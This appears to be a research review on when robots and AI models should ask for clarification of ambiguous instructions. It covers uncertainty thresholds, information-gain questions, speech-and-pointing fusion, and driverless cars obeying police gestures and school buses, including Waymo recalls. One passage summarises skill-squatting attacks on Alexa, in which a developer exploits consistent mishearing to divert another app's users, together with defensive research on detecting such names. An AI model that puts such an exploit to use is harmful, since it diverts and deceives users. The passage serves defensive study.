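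When Ivanova and colleagues ran their copy of KnowNo on 300 of the original KnowNo tasks, it succeeded in 79% and asked for help in 85%, close to the original results. This makes a faulty copy a less likely explanation for its results on AmbiK. The original tasks were also short and involved only three or four objects, while an AmbiK kitchen has about 23 on average. The paper is inconsistent about how often KnowNo kept more options for an ambiguous instruction than for its clear counterpart, with a figure below 10% in the text but 16% to 40% in a table, depending on the model. AmbiK is therefore good evidence that results on simple tasks don't carry over to harder ones, but weaker evidence about why they don't.

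### Tests with models from 2026

Newer models have the same tendency to guess. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets, with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for planning robot actions. A response counted as correct if the model asked for clarification or otherwise held back from acting.

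The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back in 39% of cases, and the robotics model in 16.5%. The models did best when the instruction mentioned an object that was not there, holding back 41.3% of the time on average. They did worst when several objects fitted the description, such as when someone said "the wooden block" and there was more than one, holding back only 2.6% of the time.

Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models were no more cautious than smaller ones, and giving them more time to reason made them hold back less often. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model construct a plausible plan rather than detect that information is missing.

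Changing the prompt made a much bigger difference. When the prompt explicitly allowed the model to hold back and included examples, the robotics model's rate rose from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 instructions, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.6%. The low scores therefore partly reflect how the models interpreted the task.

It is less clear whether these prompts make models ask at the right times. Every instruction in the collection calls for holding back, so a robot that questioned everything would score 100%. The software also built the instructions from Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions of the photographs, so if Claude overlooked or invented an object, the "correct" response may be wrong.

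Training a model to ask questions does not always make it ask when an instruction is ambiguous. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded during training for asking questions. When told to fetch a "timekeeping device" where several objects fit the description, it picked the wrong one without asking. This single failure doesn't show how often the training helped.

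Derner's test is better for showing whether a robot asks selectively, because it mixes clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe instructions. Some of the clear and ambiguous instructions are pairs from AmbiK. The test leaves out pairs where the choice was between interchangeable items of tableware, since a sensible assistant would just pick one. The models tested were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a short reasoning step. All three are small and inexpensive, so larger models might do better.

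His system, CATWAY, has the model classify each instruction ten times and also rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions turns these answers into a probability for each of the four categories. The system then acts, asks or refuses, depending on the probabilities and on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

The ratings matter because the model often gave the same answer all ten times, and a unanimous vote does not distinguish slight confidence from complete confidence. For two of the six combinations of model and reasoning setting, a version that used only the vote never carried out a clear instruction. Calibration had shown that even a unanimous "clear", the strongest possible vote, was too unreliable to act on, given the heavy penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction.

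On new household instructions, CATWAY's average penalty per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three prompting-only approaches, one of which included the exact penalty for each mistake in its prompt. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. However, it had an advantage because the prompted models had seen no labelled examples.

Derner then applied the same formula, still calibrated on household instructions, to instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot. CATWAY was significantly better in all 18 comparisons on household instructions but in only 9 of 18 in the new settings. It was never significantly worse. These tests covered only the decision about a written instruction and used no physical robot.

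*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* argued against using a model's confidence at all, because a model can be confident about an ambiguous instruction. For a similar reason, *CLUE* (2026) uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link each word to parts of the image. If "apple" is linked to several apples, the instruction is probably ambiguous, even if the model would confidently name one of them. A second, smaller network learns to recognise such patterns.

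### Asking within a model that outputs motion

The systems described so far choose an action, such as "pick up the red cup", and leave the movement to other software. A vision-language-action model does both, turning camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Most of these models start moving the arm as soon as they receive an instruction, even if it is unclear.

*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds an ambiguity check to such a model. A small vision-language model, called the planner, takes the scene and the instruction as input. If the instruction is ambiguous, the planner outputs a special marker, and the arm stays still while the system asks a question. Once the answers resolve the ambiguity, the planner rewrites the instruction and checks that the object is there. It then either refuses the instruction or passes it to a second network, which produces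 the movement.

It was difficult to teach the system to move without it losing its ability to ask questions. Lin and colleagues first trained the planner on 1,150 artificial dialogues, then used 410 recorded demonstrations to train the network that produces the movement. When they let the second stage change even part of the planner, the planner completely lost its ability to resolve ambiguity, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The demonstrations contained only clear instructions, so nothing in them preserved that ability.

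Keeping the planner fixed prevented this, but the movement network still needed the planner's output in a usable form. When a simple averaging step connected the two, the representations of different instructions for the same camera image were more than 95% alike, so the movement network could not identify which fruit to pick up. Lin and colleagues solved this with a small connecting network that adjusts the instruction's representation based on the image. With the planner fixed and this network in place, the arm succeeded in 93% of trials that required putting fruit on a plate.

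Across 11 tasks with 20 trials each, including pouring water and stacking blocks, the system identified the right object and finished the job in 82.7% of trials. An established model, π0, succeeded in 79.1% when it received clear instructions from the start. Combining π0 with a planner 36 times as large gave a success rate of 78.2% from ambiguous instructions. These differences are too small to rank the systems, but the results show that a small planner can handle the necessary conversation without lowering the arm's success rate.

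The test was fairly narrow, because the dialogues used images from the same demonstrations and covered the same four types of task as the test, such as choosing among three fruits or three coloured cups. When Lin and colleagues dimmed the light, success at stacking fell from 90% to 80%, and when they added a pomegranate that looked much like the apple, the system succeeded in 80% of trials. They did not test kinds of ambiguity that were new to the planner.

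### Combining speech with pointing

People often say "that one" and point. Neither the words nor the gesture may be enough, but together they can settle the matter. Suppose a red cup, a blue cup and a book are in different parts of a room. The operator says "bring me that cup" and points roughly between the blue cup and the book. The robot can score each object separately for the words and the gesture and combine the two scores by Bayes's rule:

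| Object | Score from words | Score from pointing | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Blue cup | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Book | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

*Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a robot that can fetch objects it cannot currently see. The robot explores the home beforehand and records which objects are where. When someone speaks, it compares their words with its stored labels and pictures, and estimates which direction they are pointing from a line through their eyes and wrist.

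A third score comes from the speaker's word for "this" or "that". The experiments were in Japanese, which has different words for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both. The robot multiplies the three scores and passes the five most probable objects to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which either chooses one or asks a single question.

If the operator is out of view when she speaks, the robot uses several microphones to locate her by her voice, then turns towards her to see where she is pointing.

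Oyama and colleagues gave 90 instructions of varying detail in a test home with 114 recorded objects. The table compares the robot with a person who took its place.

| Instruction | Robot, no question | Robot, one question | Person, no question | Person, with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
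| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |
| All | 36% | 53% | 86% | 98% |

Asking a question helped both the person and the robot most when the instruction contained the least information. But the robot did worse after asking a question than the person did without asking one. One reason is that GPT-4o kept asking what the object was used for, which often did not narrow the choice. People may also have noticed where the speaker was looking, which the robot did not measure. In 23 of the 90 trials, the robot ranked the correct object among its five most probable but chose another.

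An earlier system by the same group, which did not ask questions or use microphones, was right 42% of the time when the operator was in view. When she was out of view, it was right for 27% of the instructions that named a type of object and could not handle "Bring me that" at all. The new robot was right 53% of the time in both conditions, but this result depends partly on an assumption. Oyama and colleagues had collected the sound and gesture data in advance, and they assumed that the robot would see the gesture whenever it located the voice to within 29 degrees. It located the voice that accurately every time, but they expect it to do worse in a noisy home.

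### Exploited mishearing

A robot or voice assistant can mishear an instruction and interpret the wrong words, and other people can exploit this. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, found that Alexa consistently misheard certain words in the same way. A malicious developer could therefore give an app (a "skill", in Amazon's terms) a name that Alexa tended to hear in place of another app's name, and so receive that app's users without their knowledge. A check for ambiguity would not help, because the misheard name matches exactly one app. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2019), in *Dangerous Skills*, built a scanner that detects app names that sound alike. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, examined the apps in Amazon's stores and found no substantial abuse of this kind.

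## When should a robot ask, and what should it ask?

To decide when a robot should ask, a designer has to put the cost of a question and the cost of a wrong action on the same scale. Suppose a wrong action costs 20 and a question costs 1. If the robot's belief in its most probable candidate is *p*, acting immediately has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − *p*). Asking costs 1, and if the answer is always right, the robot then makes no mistake. Asking is therefore cheaper whenever

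20 × (1 − p) > 1, which means p < 1 − 1/20 = 0.95

In the two-cup example, six pushes that leaned slightly left raised the robot's belief in the left cup to 0.92. That is below the 0.95 threshold, so the robot should still ask. Eight such pushes would raise its belief above 0.95.

People sometimes misunderstand a question or answer carelessly. If 5% of answers lead the robot to a wrong action, asking costs 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, and the threshold falls to 0.90. In general:

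threshold = 1 − (cost of a question ÷ cost of a wrong action) − share of misleading answers

A robot should thus ask less often when the answers are less reliable. With perfect answers, the threshold depends only on how bad a wrong action is relative to a question. If a wrong action is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.5, and if it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is 0.999. The formula also works only if the robot's belief is calibrated.

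### What the threshold leaves out

Some mistakes do more harm than others. In Ding and colleagues' example of the surgeon and the two vials, suppose that wrongly passing the harmless extract has a harm score of 20 and wrongly passing the lethal anaesthetic has a score of 10,000. If the robot is 97% sure that the surgeon wants the extract, the expected harm of acting is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, so it can pass the extract without asking. If it is 97% sure that the surgeon wants the anaesthetic, the expected harm is 0.03 × 10,000 = 300, so it should ask.

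If 5% of answers mislead the robot, the formula never gives a threshold above 0.95, even when a mistake would do irreversible harm. A robot that was 97% sure about the anaesthetic would therefore hand it over without asking. This happens because the formula assumes that the robot drops its own belief and follows the answer. If the robot instead treats the answer as evidence and applies Bayes's rule, a "yes" raises its belief from 0.97 to 0.998, and a "no" lowers it to 0.63. After a "no", it can ask again or keep hold of the vial. But a second question helps only if it would catch the error in the first answer, which it won't if the surgeon has misread the label and gives the same answer again.

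If a robot's decision rule assigns any finite penalty to causing a death, however large, the robot is justified in acting without asking once it is confident enough in its interpretation. A designer may prefer to always require confirmation before an irreversible action.

The formula also leaves out what else could happen while the robot waits for an answer. A joystick operator keeps pushing, and a few more pushes may make the operator's intent clear without a question. Sometimes the robot can make a movement that is useful for every candidate and ask later. In other tasks the delay does harm, as when a pan burns while the robot asks which cloth to use.

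Annoyance is harder to quantify because it probably grows with each question, but the formula gives the tenth question in an hour the same penalty as the first. People who get too many questions may also start answering without thinking, which would make their answers less reliable and so lower the threshold.

### Choosing a question by information gain

Once a robot has decided to ask, it can choose the question that should remove the most uncertainty:

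information gain = entropy before the question − average entropy after the answer

Suppose an operator asks for a mug and there are four, all equally likely:

| Mug | Size | Colour | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Red | Plain |
| B | Large | Blue | Plain |
| C | Small | Red | Plain |
| D | Small | Red | Striped |

With four equally likely mugs, the entropy is 2 bits. The question "large or small?" leaves two mugs whatever the answer, so it reduces the entropy to 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit. The question "red or blue?" identifies the mug if the answer is "blue", but three times out of four the answer is "red" and three mugs remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

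If the robot asks about size first, it always needs two questions in total. Asking about colour first takes one, two or three questions, with an average of 2.25.

The best question depends on the robot's beliefs as well as the objects. If the operator usually drinks from the blue mug, the robot might assign it a probability of 0.5 and each of the other three mugs one sixth. The colour question then yields 1 bit of information, and the size question only 0.92.

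Information gain also counts differences that don't matter. If the operator would be equally happy with either small mug, asking about the pattern has no practical value, even though her answer would remove uncertainty about which one she had in mind.

### Questions that people can answer easily

People may find some attributes of an object harder to judge or remember than others. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, use information gain and a ranking of how easily people can recall each attribute to choose what a robot should ask about. A vision-language model finds the candidate objects in an image and lists their colour, size, shape, material, and any text or illustration. The system picks the attribute with the highest information gain, treating all the objects as equally likely, and breaks ties by picking the one people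 find easiest to recall. The vision-language model then turns that attribute into a question, such as whether the person wants the red, orange or white book.

The ranking came from an online survey with 1,200 responses. People looked at a picture of an object, closed the picture, and ranked the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. Text came first for books, drinks and packaged treats, and colour came first for cups and bins. Size came last in all six categories.

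The ranking only breaks ties, so the system would still ask "large or small?" about the four mugs, even though people ranked colour first and size last for cups. A designer could instead account for a question's difficulty by including the probability of a wrong answer in the information gain calculation. If people misjudge size 10% of the time, the size question gains only 0.53 bits. An error rate of about 3% would already make the colour question better, assuming people never get the colour wrong.

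Terashima and colleagues tested the system on 120 scenes from a university campus. Crowdsourced participants answered three questions about each scene, one from each method, and ranked them by how easy they were to answer. The vision-language model then used each answer to locate the object.

| Method | Object identified | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes any question it likes | 79.4% | 2.67 |
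| Model chooses one attribute to ask about | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, with the ranking for ties | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The short questions about one attribute were easier to answer, but they improved the object identification rate only when the system calculated which attribute to ask about. The experiment did not include a version that used information gain alone, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

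The conditions were also favourable. The researchers selected scenes in which one good question was enough, and they removed objects that the vision-language model had failed to detect. Participants could look at the image while they answered, but someone asking a robot to fetch a mug from another room would have to remember what the mug looks like.

### Asking through the controls

A robot can also get information from the operator's next movement, without words. Gopinath and Argall's algorithm for choosing the control mode does this by scoring the belief that each of its simulated movements would produce:

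score = w × (highest probability × gap between the top two × total of all pairwise differences) + (1 − w) × later divergence

The last term measures how quickly the goals' probabilities would diverge if the movement continued. The researchers set *w* to 0.5, which gives the immediate and later effects equal weight. A mode's score is the sum of the scores for all the movements it allows.

Suppose two cups stand side by side and the belief is evenly split between them. If a simulated movement to the left changes the belief to 0.8 and 0.2, the product in the first bracket is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.29. A movement to the right gives the same product. Raising the hand leaves the belief at 0.5 each, so the gap and the product are both zero. The algorithm therefore chooses a mode that allows sideways movement.

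However, the product can miss useful information. If a movement would rule out six of eight cups and leave the other two equally likely, entropy would fall from 3 bits to 1. But the gap between the top two would be zero, so the movement would get no credit in the first bracket and only the last term could reward it.

In the pilot study, eight people used a joystick and a head array to reach for objects, pour from a cup and put it down. They could ask the algorithm for a mode whenever they wanted, but had to ask at least once per trial. The robot blended its own motion with theirs whether or not the algorithm was available.

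The algorithm significantly reduced button presses only with the head array, which had seven modes. With the joystick, people switched modes manually less often, but the button presses needed to ask for help cancelled out the gain. They did not finish significantly faster with either device. They succeeded in 92.5% of trials with the algorithm and 97.9% without it, but with only 14 failures in total, the difference may be due to chance.

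In the same study, the algorithm took about 2 to 2.5 seconds to choose a mode, in trials that typically lasted 10 to 40 seconds. Participants strongly preferred having the algorithm, but only four of the eight called it user-friendly. Gopinath and Argall suggest that the delay may have frustrated people, and that they may not have understood why the algorithm chose the mode it did. Some participants asked for a mode and then immediately switched out of it without moving the robot, so the request took time and the robot learned nothing from it.

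### Moving the robot to get a clearer signal

A later version by Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, replaces the combined score with mutual information, which is the information gain expected from the operator's next signal:

I(s) = Σ b(g) × Σ [ P(u | g, s) × log₂( P(u | g, s) ÷ P(u | s) ) ]

Here *s* is the robot's position and control mode. The first sum runs over the goals and the second over the signals *u* that the operator might give. P(u | s) is the probability of a signal averaged over all the goals. If each signal is equally likely under every goal, the logarithm is always zero and the robot will learn nothing about the goal from the next signal.

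In the two-cup example from the noisy-rational model, the information in the operator's next push depends on how reliable she is. The push provides an average of 0.77 bits about which cup she wants when β is 5, but only 0.10 when β is 1. A reliable answer to "left or right?" would provide 1 bit. Spoken questions are therefore more valuable for people whose movements are noisy, provided they can answer easily. The version for the sip-and-puff straw builds each person's measured errors into the likelihoods.

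The robot and the operator take turns, and the operator hands over control by pausing for 1.5 to 2 seconds. If the entropy of the robot's belief about her goal is high, the robot moves to a nearby position, or changes to a mode, from which her next signal should be most informative. It penalizes being far from the probable goals, so that it doesn't go far out of its way to gather information. If the entropy is low, it moves towards the most probable goal. The operator can't interrupt the robot's turn.

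Nine people tested this by using a straw to steer a simulated robot towards one of three or four goals. In the comparison condition, the robot used its turn to move towards the most probable goal even when it was unsure. With the information-seeking version, people switched modes less often, took fewer turns and finished faster, all by statistically significant margins. Their reported workload did not differ significantly.

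Participants rated the information-seeking robot as quicker to work out their goal, but the other robot as better at helping them move towards it. This suggests a milder version of the frustration that Javdani and colleagues expected, since a movement that helps the robot learn may not look like progress.

### When the robot lacks the skill

Park and colleagues' CLARA uses a written description of the robot's abilities to separate ambiguous commands from infeasible ones. The system in Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) instead checks the movements the robot can produce.

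The robot's motion software first proposes ten possible movements. A second model predicts what each one would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results in words. The vision-language model then compares them with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. A calibrated threshold decides which options remain:

- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
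- If several options remain, it asks the operator what she wants.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks her to guide the arm and uses her corrections to improve its skill.

Unlike KnowNo, the system therefore doesn't assume that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses.

The vision-language model tended to accept whatever movements it was given. In one example, the instruction is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole. The model confidently chose that result without considering that the operator might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list what the operator might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the movements separately under each one. If the list includes the possibility that she is left-handed, "none of the above" gets some probability, which gives the robot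 a reason to ask.

They tested the system on a Franka arm that put a cup into a bin or a block into a hole, and on a simulated task. They report that it succeeded more often on ambiguous instructions than an uncalibrated version did, but they give the gain as 30% in the introduction and 15% in the results. With 20 ambiguous trials for each task, a gain of 15 percentage points is only three trials.

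The system also needed less manual correction than two other methods of collecting it. The table shows the average share of steps per trial in which a person intervened.

| Task | Asks only when no movement fits | Person decides when to step in | Robot asks when its motion models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block into hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated task | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

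In these figures, a spoken question counts as one step because answering was judged easier than guiding the arm. If answering took as much effort as several steps of guidance, the small advantage on the block task could disappear.

Sometimes a robot can't carry out an instruction, however skilled it is, because the object isn't there. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that asks a follow-up question when an instruction is ambiguous and reports that it lacks information when the task is impossible. One test instruction requires a skateboard in a house that has none. The planner has a complete list of the house's contents, so it can rule the skateboard out. A robot that relies on its camera can't do so as easily, because it may have failed to see the skateboard.

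### How often models ask

Current models ask for clarification much less often than their error rates warrant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model must pick it out from 24 similar ones. The model can't see the target pattern, and the person can't see the pieces. A robot has the same problem when it must choose between objects that look alike, though the study didn't involve one. The researchers gave three OpenAI models recorded turns from earlier games.

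To estimate how many turns called for a question, they checked how often GPT-4.1, the AI player in the original game, had placed the wrong piece. It had in 103 of the 220 turns used to check GPT-5 with images, or about 47%. The last two columns of the table show how often each model asked when GPT-4.1 was wrong and when it was right.

| Model | Asked, pieces shown as images | Asked, pieces described in text | Original player wrong (images) | Original player right (images) |
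|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 22.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% |

GPT-5 asked twice as often when the original player had gone wrong, but it still asked in fewer than a quarter of those turns. The other two models asked too rarely to tell whether they asked at the right moments. GPT-5.5, which is newer than GPT-5, asked less often and was more accurate, but it still chose the wrong piece in about a third of its placements.

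The 47% is only a rough guide to how many questions were needed. GPT-5 might have chosen correctly on some turns where GPT-4.1 failed, and some errors came from misreading the image, which a question might not fix. But when two pieces fit a description, a guess will be right half the time, and the turn then counts as needing no question.

Asking few questions can also be reasonable if mistakes do little harm. Under the threshold rule, a model that is right about 53% of the time, as GPT-4.1 was, should ask only if placing a wrong piece is more than about twice as bad as asking a question. In a puzzle, the person could have the piece moved, provided she found out about the mistake. A mistake would be far worse relative to a question for a robot holding a metal bowl in front of a microwave.

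Applying the threshold rule to these models would not fully solve the problem. When Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 separately for a probability for each piece, it gave its chosen piece 0.55 on average, close to its accuracy. But these probabilities were not much help in telling its correct choices from its mistakes. A randomly selected correct placement had a higher probability than a randomly selected wrong one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the three models, flagging the more uncertain half of the placements would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but it would also flag 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

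The models' uncertainty depended heavily on the kind of ambiguity. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the models became more uncertain and more often held back from placing a piece. When the researchers kept the instruction the same and added pieces that looked like the target, accuracy fell sharply, but the models' uncertainty rose only about a fifth as much and they almost never held back more often. A model often moved its highest probability to one of the wrong pieces and stayed nearly as confident, instead of spreading probability across the similar ones. A robot that asks only when its confidence falls below a threshold would therefore ask often about "place the next piece", but rarely about "place the spiral piece" when six similar spirals were on the table.

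## How do driverless cars read directions from police officers and bus drivers?

A robot fetching a mug can ask which one the person wants, but a driverless car can rarely ask a police officer at an intersection what he means, because he is busy managing several streams of traffic. The car has to obey him even though he is a signaller rather than an operator, with no controls for the car and no interest in where its passenger is going.

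When someone raises a palm towards a line of cars, a driverless car's software has to work out what the gesture means, whether it is for this car or the next lane, whether the person has the authority to direct traffic, whether the order overrides a green light, and how long it stays in force. Research on gesture recognition deals mostly with what gestures mean. But the crash that led to a recall in November 2026 by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, seems to have depended on how long an order lasts.

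### From body pose to command

Many research systems recognise gestures in two stages. A pose estimator first finds the shoulders, elbows, wrists and other joints in each video frame, which reduces the person to a stick figure. A classifier then examines how the figure moves over time, because a single frame of a raised hand could belong to a stop signal or a greeting.

Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, applied this method to real traffic video of pedestrians. They calculated 76 features of posture and movement from the joints and used them to sort the gestures into "stop", "go", "thank and greet" and "no gesture". The classifier was right 87% of the time, and hand position and speed were especially useful for telling the gestures apart.

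That leaves about one error in eight, and the figure doesn't separate errors that are usually harmless, such as missing a thank-you, from those that could cause a crash, such as mistaking "stop" for "go". The result also may not apply to police officers, who use different gestures and often repeat them.

Researchers have had little data on police gestures. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) identifies only one public dataset, with 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating eight Chinese traffic police signals. The dataset's labels start later than the gestures, to give a model more information before it has to classify them. According to the survey, this is a flaw because it rewards late recognition. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres for every second of delay.

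*RSC-GestureNet* (2026) uses a newer public collection, CTPGesture, and takes into account how reliable its pose estimates are. An officer's wrists and elbows convey most of the meaning of a command, but darkness, blur, distance and objects in the way can all corrupt their estimated positions. The system is also "causal", meaning that it uses only the frames received so far, which is necessary in a car because it can't wait for the end of the video.

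### Addressee, authority and the traffic light

An officer can stop traffic on one street with his left hand while waving traffic on another through with his right, so the software has to combine its reading of each gesture with evidence about whom it is meant for.

Suppose a driverless car's software assigns a probability of 0.87 that a person's gesture means "stop", 0.8 that it is meant for this car, and 0.95 that the person has the authority to give it. If these three conditions are independent, the probability that the car has been given a valid order to stop is 0.87 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.66.

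For a car already moving slowly, 0.66 is ample reason to stop, because a needless stop usually delays the car by only a few seconds. The same 0.66 would be far too low for an order to drive through a red light. A sensible design therefore requires more evidence of authority before the car obeys "go" than before it obeys "stop". Hogan (2026), in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer's detour leads onto a highway where the car is not allowed to drive.

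*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* notes that an officer's instructions take priority over everything else at an intersection. So even when the officer is facing another street, a green light no longer means that the car may go.

### The crash of 8 May 2026

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo came to an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes Waymo's recall filing, says the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of him. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, also says the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily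 obstructed him.

A crash report that Waymo sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, probably describes the same event. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) is dated May 2026, with the day withheld. At 10:01 a.m. in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo was heading west in the rightmost lane. It stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, then moved off after the cross traffic had cleared. An officer directed a southbound passenger car into the intersection. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the front left of the other car struck its front right. The Waymo was travelling at 8 miles an hour. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars were towed.

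If this is the same crash, the officers were consistent in holding the Waymo and letting the other car through, and the other driver followed an officer's direction. The crash report attributes the Waymo's pause to cross traffic and mentions neither an order to stop nor an officer hidden from view, so on its own it reads like an ordinary failure to yield.

Waymo began sending a software update to its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It filed the recall, number 26E087, on 19 November. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), but a software recall like this doesn't take cars off the road. According to AutoSpies, Waymo filed so late partly because it had been discussing with NHTSA how driverless taxis should handle manual traffic control.

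### How long an order lasts

A gesture takes a second or two, but the order can stay in force much longer. A driver who sees a raised palm and then loses sight of the officer behind a truck normally assumes she still has to wait. A driverless car's software needs some equivalent of that assumption.

Waymo has not made its design public, so nobody outside the company can say exactly what went wrong. The calculation below shows one kind of error that would fit the accounts of the crash. Other faults would fit them too, such as a program that responds only to gestures in the current image and keeps no record of earlier ones.

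Suppose the software's belief in "stop" is 0.99 when the officer disappears from view. Its model, a version of the hidden Markov model used for joystick goals, assumes a fixed chance in every second that the order has lapsed. With no new evidence, the belief after *t* seconds is

belief = 0.99 × (1 − chance of lapse per second)ᵗ

| Seconds out of view | Belief in "stop", 2% chance per second | Belief in "stop", 30% chance per second |
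|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.03 |

In the 2% model, an order to stop lasts 50 seconds on average. In the 30% model, the average is just over three seconds, so a passing bus is enough to make "go" the more likely reading. Both models recognised the gesture equally well.

A cautious decision rule helps less than one might expect. If moving off against an order is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when the probability it assigns to "stop" drops below about 0.01. That takes 13 seconds with the 30% model and almost four minutes with the 2% model, which is a long time to block a lane if the officer has left.

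The better remedy is to distinguish an officer who is hidden from one who has left. Suppose the car's belief in "stop" has fallen to 0.90, the officer stays in place for as long as his order applies, and the cameras detect a visible officer 95% of the time. If they have a clear view of his position and find nobody, Bayes's rule lowers the belief to 0.31, because the cameras would rarely miss him if he were still there. If a truck blocks the view, they would find nobody whether or not he had left, so the belief should stay at 0.90. Software that doesn't account for the truck will treat the blocked view as an empty spot.

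An intersection that looks clear isn't always safe to enter. Officers often let one stream of traffic clear before they release the next, so the intersection is briefly empty while every order to stop still applies. Another vehicle may also be hidden, as one was behind an obstruction in the May crash.

A designer could instead keep the order in force until an officer cancels it or the car detects that nobody is directing traffic. The car would sometimes get stuck and need someone's help. Police can already talk to Waymo's staff through the car, although this takes up an officer's time during an emergency. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a Waymo that stood in an ambulance's path after a shooting in March 2026. An officer appeared to speak to the company through the car's external speaker, then got in and drove the car away. Waymo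 said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. The head of the local ambulance service did not believe the delay had affected any patient.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Waymo's cars moved too early at stopped school buses, even though a school bus's signals avoid most of the difficulties of a hand signal. The driver switches on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm, which have one standard meaning and apply by law to the traffic around the bus. They also show when the order ends, because the driver then switches off the lights and pulls in the arm.

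Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

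The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November 2025, it had updated every affected car to prioritize staying stopped for the bus.

In both recalls, cars stopped as ordered and then moved while the order was still in force, but the causes differed. The school bus's signal was visible, but the software gave more weight to a competing reason to move, so a better memory for hidden signals would not have helped. In May 2026, the car could not detect whether the officer was still holding it back, a problem the rule about school buses would not have solved. The school bus fault also shows how a change to one part of the software can expose a weakness in another, since the feature for priority vehicles had existed before August 2025 without causing this behaviour.

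The update did not end the violations. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, cited a letter from Austin's school district that documented 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after Waymo told the district it had fixed the software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

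Some of these cars may have failed for another reason. When NHTSA opened its original investigation in 2025, it described a Waymo that approached a bus from a side street and failed to "stop and remain stopped." That wording covers both cars that never stopped properly and cars that left too soon. The history is still a reason to be cautious about the update for officers' signals, which Waymo finished only two weeks before it filed the recall.

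### A police car that signals by swerving

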